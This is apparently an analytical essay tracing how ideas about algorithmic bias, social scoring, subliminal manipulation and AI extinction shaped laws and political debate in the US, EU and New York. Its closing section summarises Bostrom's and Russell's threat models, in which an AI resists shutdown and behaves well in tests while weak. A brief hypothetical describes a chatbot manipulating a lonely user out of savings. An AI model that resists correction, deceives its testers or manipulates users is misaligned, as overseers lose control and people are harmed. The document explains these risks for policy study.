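Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had calculated the wrong thing. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the score needs to mean the same for everyone. COMPAS did fairly well by this standard, which statisticians call predictive parity, even in ProPublica's own tables, where 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest.

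Both sides' arithmetic was correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that the gaps ProPublica found follow directly from using a score with predictive parity on two groups whose rates of reoffending differ. In an invented example with two groups of 100 people, a tool works equally well in both if it flags 60% of those who will reoffend and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

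| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| People flagged wrongly | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent member of group B. One could make the rates equal by flagging more people in group B, until 32 of its 80 innocent members were flagged. But then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in group B, or 27%, would go on to reoffend, a much lower share than in group A.

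The general rule takes three steps. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In a group of N people, the correct flags number pN(1 − FNR). The wrong flags are that number times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

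A risk tool has predictive parity if the people it labels high-risk are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal false-positive or false-negative rates, unless it makes no mistakes. In ProPublica's tables, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

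The proof doesn't settle which measure is fair. If a high score keeps people in jail before trial, the false-positive rate shows who is harmed by mistakes, which is a strong reason to care about it. But the direct way to equalise it is to use a different cut-off for each race. Two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which an American court would probably not allow. Neither side's measure can detect bias in the data, which record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, p is too high for them, and a score can match the arrest data perfectly while overstating how dangerous they are.

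ProPublica also made a mistake in its data. It dropped people without two full years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, which were central to the story.

### New York's bill loses its source code

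In August 2017, within fifteen months of ProPublica's investigation of criminal risk scores, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use. In ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, Vacca credits the investigation with inspiring the bill. Such naming is the strongest grade of evidence, although ProPublica was reporting on its own influence. The evidence that O'Neil's and Pasquale's books influenced the bill is weaker, because they covered the same subject shortly beforehand but Vacca does not mention them in the article.

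Vacca's original bill would have required agencies to publish the source code of any algorithm they used for "targeting services", imposing penalties or policing, and to let the public test it. The mayor's office objected that this would endanger privacy and the city's computer security. Others warned that people could use the code to cheat the benefits system, and companies feared for their trade secrets, as InfoQ (2018) reported. The council dropped the requirement and voted unanimously for a task force instead. New York City Council's *Local Law 49 of 2018* (2018) covers "automated decision systems", which include software that only assists in a decision.

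The idea of publishing source code, which the council gave up, came from the black box metaphor, which suggests opening the box. But ProPublica's reporters never saw COMPAS's calculations, which Northpointe kept secret. They found the disparity by comparing scores with what happened afterwards. Source code would have added little, because COMPAS is not an intricate program. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. A duty to publish anonymized scores and outcomes would have been closer to the ProPublica investigation that inspired the bill. It would also have answered the objections about security and trade secrets, though not all of those about privacy.

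The task force's powers were too weak to make up for the loss. Its members complained that the city would not tell them which systems its agencies used. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) delivered its report that November, and in December a coalition of critics responded with the AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019). Rashida Richardson, who had testified at Senator Thune's hearing in June, edited the critics' report. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that contributed to it, told the council that the task force "fell short of its mandate". A later local law requires the city to publish a yearly list of its algorithmic tools. The list is now longer than ever, but the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

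### Reasons for a refusal of credit

A system can be a black box because it is complex, not only because it is secret. Even a lender that owns a complex model may be unable to explain why it rejected an applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulation require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that this duty applies in full to lenders that use "complex algorithms", and that they cannot excuse themselves because their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

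The bureau's announcement referred to "black-box credit models", but this is poor evidence that Pasquale's book influenced it. Engineers had used "black box" for decades, and computer scientists applied it to neural networks long before 2015, so the bureau's lawyers could have picked up the term almost anywhere. Pasquale testified to Congress on financial technology in 2017, which shows he had access to lawmakers, but not that he had access to the bureau. The duty itself also predates the book by forty years.

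The circular made better use of the metaphor as policy than the New York bill had. It did not require companies to publish anything, but it barred lenders from using a model if they could not give the true reasons for a refusal. Its weakness is that an examiner would find it hard to tell whether the reasons were true. Software can generate plausible reasons for a complex model's decisions after the fact, and two such methods may give different reasons for the same refusal.

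The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). Lenders must still give specific reasons, since the circular only interpreted the statute and the regulation. But without the bureau's stated view that opacity is no defence, they have less fear of an enforcement case.

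### "Bias" in Congress

On 22 May 2019 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on facial recognition and civil rights. Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, testified, and members of both parties picked up the paper's theme that the technology works worst on women and people with darker skin. *Coded Bias* cannot have influenced the hearing, because the film came out the next year and includes footage of it.

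Members were chiefly worried about police, who use software that matches a face to a database of suspects. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and a program can be poor at one task and good at the other. Still, members were largely right to infer that face matching had similar racial disparities. That December the US standards agency NIST reported on 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces ten to a hundred times as often as white ones, although the most accurate showed much smaller gaps. Bills for a federal moratorium followed the hearing, but none passed.

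A month before the hearing, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Wyden's announcement mentioned algorithms that help to decide whether people buy a home, get a job "or even go to jail", which suggests risk scores such as COMPAS without naming them. The phrase "algorithmic accountability" came from journalism. In 2014 Nicholas Diakopoulos, then at Columbia University, used it in the title of a report on how reporters can investigate black boxes. ProPublica later applied it to Vacca's bill. The evidence that the federal bill drew on journalism is shared wording and timing.

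The 2019 bill directed the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies assess their high-risk systems for "accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy, and security", but it defined neither "fairness" nor "bias". If a company covered by the bill used the invented tool above, it could report no bias, since a flag means the same in both groups. A critic could report severe bias, since innocent members of group A receive four times as many false flags. Both would be using a recognised measure, and the bill gave no way to choose between them. It also didn't specify which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large, or what must happen once a company finds one. It is normal to leave such questions to a regulator, but the COMPAS dispute was entirely about them.

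The sponsors' 2022 version of the act referred to "differential performance" and listed characteristics to check, including race, sex, age and disability. This is closer to an instruction an engineer could follow, but it still doesn't specify which kind of performance. The sponsors reintroduced the act in 2023 and 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

### The impact ratio in Local Law 144

New York City went further and regulated hiring software. Council Member Laurie Cumbo introduced the bill in early 2020, after the council's attempts to make the city's own algorithms transparent had faltered. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify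 candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The law defines bias as disparate impact, meaning different results for different groups regardless of intent, and limits the groups to sex, race and ethnicity. Under the city's rule, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number of applicants. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

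That figure matters because US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so under this law an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could publish the number and keep using the tool.

The auditor must work out ratios for sex, for race, and for the two combined. The city's official example shows why the combinations are useful. Women do almost as well as men in it (0.979), and no racial group falls below 0.84, but the combined figures are worse:

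| Group in the city's example | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only Native American women have a ratio below four-fifths. But they make up 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, and the rule lets an auditor leave out any group under 2%, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only low ratio in the city's own example. There is a reason to exempt small groups, since with 17 applicants, one more success would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, and a ratio that unstable is weak evidence for or against bias.

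Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and counts how many people in each group score above it. This works badly when an employer interviews only the top 5%. Men and women could be equally likely to beat the median even if nearly everyone in the top 5% was a man. The audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1.

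This method is very different from ProPublica's analysis. Its error rates required knowing what each defendant did later, and nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. Auditors can calculate selection rates without that information, which makes them practical for an annual audit. But an impact ratio can't distinguish a tool that wrongly rejects good candidates from one that reflects real differences in qualifications. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

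### Who complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for evidence that the law was working and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that weighs a software score and an interview at 50% each is not covered, but would be if it raised the software's share to 51%. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, so an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

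Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue under federal or state law, whereas fines under the city's law come to at most $547,500 a year by the study's estimate.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The student project had found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because one audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

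The more serious defect was that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that 40 of 100 women and half of the men go forward, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and none succeeded, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If all 50 succeeded, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%. A worse problem arose with test data, which the rule allows when an employer lacks enough real data. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.

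Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. In November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

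Local Law 144 is still the clearest case of a popular worry about algorithms becoming a number that an official can check. Its failures come mostly from who decides whether the law applies, and a better definition of bias would not have fixed them.

### "Woke AI"

In late 2022, conservative commentators and some technology investors began using "bias" to mean the political slant of chatbots. They collected examples of ChatGPT refusing to joke about one group while joking about another. Their best evidence came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew popes, Vikings and America's founders as people of other races or another sex. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense.

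In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It describes the Gemini pictures without naming Google, along with a program that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people and another that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order plainly borrowed these anecdotes, which had already circulated on social media and in opinion columns. There is also evidence that commentators took part. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that when colleagues asked how to define "woke" he had sent them to Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist and writer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, Sacks's own podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the event where Trump announced the order.

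The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. They must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and fails to correct the problem, its contract must make it pay for removing its system. The order also requires the budget office to leave vendors room to choose their methods, and to let them disclose a model's instructions and test results instead of its inner workings.

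There is a reasonable case for this. A government may specify what it buys, and Gemini's pictures were inaccurate because of hidden instructions its users had not asked for. Disclosure is a sensible answer to that black box complaint. The model that would praise only some races was also biased in the older sense of treating groups unequally.

Critics object to what the order counts as bias. Its only named example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately explained why some scholars see systemic racism in arrest data would comply with the first principle but might, on a hostile reading, breach the second. A cautious vendor could train its model to avoid the topic, which would make it less truthful. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's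 *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". There is also no agreed test of neutrality. The order's operative clauses, which a vendor can largely satisfy by disclosure, are milder than its purpose section, which calls diversity policy an "existential threat to reliable AI".

### Colorado drops "algorithmic discrimination"

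The two meanings of bias came into conflict over a Colorado law. In 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive state act on high-risk AI systems. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. By including the word "unlawful", the act left existing civil rights law to determine which differences counted as discrimination. Businesses also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

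EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original Colorado act, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" and that legislators tried and failed to amend it twice in 2025. They did postpone it from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued another order, which singled out the act on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported.

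The complaint about false results has some mathematical support. Where groups differ in the outcome a model predicts, giving them equal results usually reduces accuracy, as group B's extra flags showed. But the act required reasonable care, not equal results, and American employers had been subject to disparate-impact law since the 1970s. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, because the act did not specify a measure, so a company could not know in advance which one a court would apply.

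Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The phrase no longer appears in the text. The new act applies to automated tools that businesses use for "consequential decisions", and its duties concern notice, record-keeping and human review. Discrimination in such decisions remains illegal under older laws, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and their customers cannot shift responsibility for it to each other by contract. Businesses will also have to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected, in a scheme that Goodwin compares to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

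## Where did the EU's ban on social scoring come from?

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act bans social scoring, meaning certain uses of AI to rate people on their behaviour or character. The ban was a response to a system that Europeans knew mainly from alarming reports about China, many of them wrong. By contrast, the hiring tools and criminal risk scores that American journalists exposed were already in everyday use. When the European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, the press widely took it to be aimed at China.

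### One score for every citizen

In 2014 the Chinese government announced plans for a "social credit system". In the version that became familiar abroad, the state gives each citizen a single number, calculated from surveillance, purchases and online posts, that determines who gets a loan, a job or a train ticket. Journalists often compared the system to "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. The state hardly appears in the episode, in which people rate each other out of five after every encounter and a woman whose average falls can't board her flight.

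In *Personal Scoring in the EU*, Kayser-Bril (2019) argued that it was irrational to fear a single score covering every part of life, because such a score would be "impractical and useless". For example, a prisoner might score well with the guards for good behaviour and badly with everyone else.

Scholars who have studied the Chinese system describe something more bureaucratic that mostly concerns companies. Agencies record whether firms obey regulations, share the records so they can act together against offenders, and pass them to banks as evidence about small borrowers with little credit history. Some local governments have run voluntary scoring pilots that offer residents cheaper bus fares or exemption from library deposits. The harshest part for individuals is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments in bad faith. They can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in four- or five-star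 hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Western reports also tended to treat Sesame Credit, a private score that an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba offered its customers, as part of the system.

The popular picture had some basis in fact. Genicot, a Belgian legal researcher, reports in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that the city of Changsha proposed a scheme in which residents would gain points for giving blood or volunteering with the Communist Youth League and lose them for traffic offences. Scholars disagree about what Beijing originally wanted. Genicot describes the 2014 project as a far from complete attempt to rate every citizen, while others deny that the national government ever contemplated a comprehensive score. Anyone drafting a law in 2021 could have consulted corrections to the popular picture, such as Dev Lewis's essay "Separating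 Myth From Reality" in Nesta's *The AI Powered State* (2020), a British collection on AI in Chinese public services.

### Evidence that the picture shaped the ban

The AI Act never names China, so evidence of borrowing has to come from elsewhere. The best is a statement by Thierry Breton, who was commissioner for the internal market when the Commission presented the draft. In *Artificial intelligence*, Breton (2023) gave social scoring as an example of a risky application, said that "China uses it to control individuals", and added that the Commission was proposing to ban it. Breton took part in the proposal, but he was speaking two years after the draft, in a text based on a newspaper interview. His statement is good evidence of how the Commission understood the ban, but weaker evidence of how officials arrived at the wording.

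Three other items that appear in discussions of the ban's origin are too late to have influenced the first draft:

- The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, adopted an opinion in September 2021. In its press release, the EESC's *AI in Europe*, the committee warned that social scoring might gain ground in Europe "as it is doing in China". The opinion itself, the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021) in its German version, does not mention China.
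- A study for the European Parliament referred to China's system when it discussed mass surveillance. It came out in August 2021, according to Pingen (2021), in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*.
- That October the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on police use of AI. JURIST's *European Parliament adopts resolution to ban biometric identification and mass surveillance* (2021) gave China's system as the example of the social scoring that worried members.

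These show that the association with China was common in Brussels by the autumn of 2021, but not that it was the reason for the clause.

A more likely direct source is the ethics guidelines for AI published in 2019 by an expert group set up by the Commission. According to Genicot, they strongly influenced the proposal. The group accepted scoring for one limited purpose but objected to "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of a person's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" in all aspects of life. The 2021 draft followed this closely, banning scores of people's "trustworthiness" and referring in a recital to scoring "for general purpose". Genicot thinks the experts clearly had China in mind, so the popular picture probably reached the drafters through them.

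The ban's wording may also reflect the Chinese example. It forbids treatment out of proportion to a person's behaviour "or its gravity". As Genicot observes, this assumes that a score punishes people for what they have done, as Changsha's would have. Most European scores are meant to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay, and gravity makes little sense as a measure of facts like having moved house twice. The word could instead have come from the EU's general principle of proportionality. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the Chinese example, as Europeans imagined it, prompted the ban. The only evidence for the influence of *Black Mirror* is its popularity in public debate.

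### From draft to law

In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the ban on social scoring to cover private companies as well as public authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) made the same request in September, by 225 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, and mentioned decisions about loans and mortgages in its press release. The member states agreed to the extension in late 2022. In February 2023 the journalist Bertuzzi reported that the Parliament's negotiators had added it to their own amendments. In a document titled *AI Act*, the EESC later listed the wider ban among its recommendations that had become law, though the data protection authorities had asked for it first.

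| | 2021 draft | Enacted text (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose scoring it covers | Public authorities, or others acting for them | Anyone, public or private |
| What the score measures | "Trustworthiness" | Any evaluation or classification |
| Who receives a score | Individuals | Individuals or groups |
| Characteristics it may rest on | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
| Purpose, according to the recital | "General purpose" | Phrase gone; lawful scoring for "a specific purpose" unaffected |

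In *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Grady (2023) opposed the extension, calling the Chinese system a "myth" and arguing that a wider ban would hurt consumers. Grady is largely right about the Chinese system, but that does not support the claim about consumers. If the feared state score does not exist, companies that buy and combine personal data are a more realistic target than governments.

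Removing "trustworthiness" had a larger effect than its critics or supporters seem to have expected. The word was vague, but it separated judgments of character from ordinary ratings. Genicot concludes that without it, it is hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that falls outside the definition of social scoring. A credit score is an evaluation of a person based on personal characteristics, and so is an exam mark from an automated grader if it draws on work over time. Whether a score is lawful therefore depends almost entirely on what happens to people because of it.

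### Three scores under the enacted ban

The EU's ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to at least one of two kinds of worse treatment. The first is worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The second is treatment that is unjustified or too severe for what the person did.

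*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, fills in some details of the ban. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Worse treatment includes being picked out for an extra inspection, even if no harm follows. The ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. It can also apply when a human shares in the decision, provided that the score plays a "sufficiently important role". This test is harder to evade than the one in New York's hiring law, which an employer can escape by giving an interview as much weight as the software, but it is also less exact.

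The guidelines give the example of a town that scores residents' trustworthiness on such things as late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The ban clearly applies, because the punishment is far too severe for a late book and library records have nothing to do with benefits.

But the ban applies only if the town uses AI, and the AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If the council published a list of deductions, say five points for a late book, and a clerk added them up in a spreadsheet, the act would probably not apply, although data protection law would. Changsha's proposal, with its listed gains and losses, looks more like that spreadsheet than like machine learning, so the ban might miss the kind of scheme that inspired it.

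Whether the ban covers a welfare-fraud risk score depends on the data used. An agency may look for fraud using lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit, such as declared income. It may not use a spouse's nationality, a claimant's social media activity or whether the household has internet access if these have no apparent link to fraud. The guidelines refer to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated families as suspected fraudsters based on criteria that included dual nationality, stopped their payments and demanded money back, leaving many deep in debt.

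The word "unrelated" is difficult to apply. A data scientist might show that households without internet access make more false claims, then argue that the variable is relevant because it is predictive. Genicot expects banks to defend unusual credit data in the same way. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the EESC's opinion, proposed drawing the line where information is "not reasonably relevant or proportionate". Her test is sensible but leaves the same argument open, because the main question is whether society wants an agency to use a fact against someone even when it predicts accurately. The Commission expects the system's provider and user to justify their data, which should discourage the worst cases.

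Under the guidelines, a ride-hailing driver's rating is outside the ban if it is only an average of passengers' stars, because it adds up human opinions and need not involve AI. By the same reasoning, the rating system in "Nosedive" would be largely lawful. The ban could apply if the platform's software combines the stars with cancellations, routes and working hours to decide who gets the best trips. That produces an AI score, and rewarding some drivers can count as treating the rest unfavourably. The score would pass the context test, because all the data come from driving for the platform. Under the proportionality test, a slightly shorter queue for good drivers is probably justified, much as the guidelines allow an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers who return few goods. Cutting off a driver's income after two bad reviews might not be. If the platform sold its scores to landlords,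 using them against a tenant would almost certainly fail the context test.

The same distinction applies in the guidelines' insurance examples. An insurer may charge more when a device in the car records speeding, but it may not set life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank.

No court has had to decide such a case under the act. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The guidelines appeared two days later and are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover became possible that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written after that date, reports no enforcement action on social scoring so far. It describes a Dutch fraud register whose data processing the national privacy authority found unlawful, but that case fell under data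 protection and administrative law.

### A misconception or a useful mistake?

Critics of the ban argue that legislators aimed at an imaginary system and so never had to work out what they were forbidding. "Social behaviour" covers nearly everything people do. Any system that distributes something scarce leaves somebody worse off, so nearly any such system could involve "unfavourable treatment". The recital's assurance that lawful scoring may continue is close to circular, and the guidelines repeatedly call for case-by-case assessment, so a company often cannot tell in advance whether its score is legal.

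China's conduct supports part of this criticism. In November 2021 it endorsed a UNESCO recommendation against social scoring, according to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), which summarises a Politico report. Germany and Italy had proposed the language with China in mind, but China could accept it because it does not consider its own system social scoring. Since 2021 China has also published two catalogues, updated every year, that list which data may enter public credit records and which rewards and penalties may follow. Whatever the merits of the items listed, the catalogues give officials more specific guidance than the word "unrelated" does.

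Genicot supports the ban, arguing that whether a score is "social" depends on how it is used. A lawful credit score can therefore become prohibited when an employer uses it to reject a job applicant. Credit scores have spread beyond lending in the United States, Canada and Britain, where landlords and car insurers also consult them. The EU ban could stop this kind of spread, and unlike the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions, it has no exceptions for consent or contract.

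That older rule is an instructive precedent because it began with a real European system. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, which used medical certificates and details such as the parents' occupation to flag children who might need help. It flagged poor families' children more often, and the criticism helped to produce a 1978 law against decisions based solely on automated profiles. The rule later became part of EU law, and in 2023 the EU's highest court applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily when they refused loans. The court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. A broad rule can therefore acquire definite content, but this one took 45 years to get its first major ruling from that court.

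Genicot's reading fits the enacted text better than the critics' does. The Commission's agreement with it is not independent support, because Genicot sent a draft of the article to the officials working on the guidelines, and they reproduced some of its statements. The ban is useful largely because of the amendments, since the draft ban covered only governments that rate trustworthiness and would have missed the insurer, the landlord and the ride-hailing company. The Chinese example probably helped the ban pass, since Genicot notes that legislators debated the ban relatively little, but it did not help them with the cases Europe was likely to have. The imagined system still appears in the guidelines, as an unnamed government that tracks citizens' purchases and friendships and makes it hard for those with low scores to travel or rent a flat.

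### Subliminal techniques

The act's first ban, Article 5(1)(a), may also have a popular source. It prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

In September 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed messages such as "Eat popcorn" during films in a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. The claim caused an outcry, but in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data for it to mean anything. People often associate the claim with Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*, which had appeared a few months before the announcement. Packard wrote mainly about advertisers who used psychology to find out what buyers secretly wanted, and mentioned invisible messages only briefly.

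Later experiments found small effects under narrow conditions. In 2006 the psychologists Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of an iced tea at volunteers, who became more likely to choose it, but only if they were thirsty. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes with hidden messages and swapped some of the labels. Listeners tended to believe they had improved in whatever the label promised, but the messages had no effect.

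No known drafting document ties the AI Act's clause to Vicary or Packard. The phrase "subliminal techniques" has a closer source in EU law. A 1989 directive on television barred such techniques in advertising, and its successor still does. The guidelines cite that successor as a law the new ban supports. The cinema story may well have influenced the television rule, in which case it would have influenced the AI Act only indirectly, through a rule more than thirty years old.

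The 2021 draft banned only subliminal techniques, and only where they caused physical or psychological harm. The EESC doubted that this was the right target, since AI often does less to hide a message than to select who receives it. In its *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, it asked for a clause about harmful manipulation. The enacted version adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which matters more than the original wording. The draft would probably not have covered a chatbot that wins a lonely user's trust and talks them out of their savings, because the user can read what it writes.

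## How did "extinction" and "superintelligence" reach hearings, debates and leaders' speeches?

The idea that machines might outthink people and then displace them is older than the popular books about it. Alan Turing predicted in the 1950s that machines would take control (Euronews, 2025), and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines. Politicians mostly left the idea alone until 2023, and members of the European Parliament voted to cut "the survival of the species" from their robotics draft. Then, within a few months in 2023, US senators, the president of the European Commission and a British prime minister repeated warnings from open letters and essays.

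### Two books

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He used the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, and argued that such a machine could be dangerous without malice. High intelligence can serve any goal, however silly, and his best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Whatever its goal, the machine will pursue it better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it has a reason to resist interference. A machine that understood this would behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests proves little. Bostrom concluded that people must work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one.

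Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a similar case in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what its owner wants. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Letting the owner stop a bad plan raises this to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone. This works only if the owner can recognise a bad plan, and the benefit disappears once the machine is certain of what the owner wants. Politicians have taken up Russell's warning much more often than his remedy.

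Officials mostly learned of the books' ideas from people who had read them. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and in July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". His warning came five years before ChatGPT and had little effect.

### The pause letter and "God-like AI"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier made the film *Slaughterbots*, published an open letter. The letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It also asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Its first note cites both Bostrom's book and Russell's, and Russell signed the letter.

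A week later the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that everyone on Earth would die without a complete halt. A Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about this the next day, and people in the room laughed.

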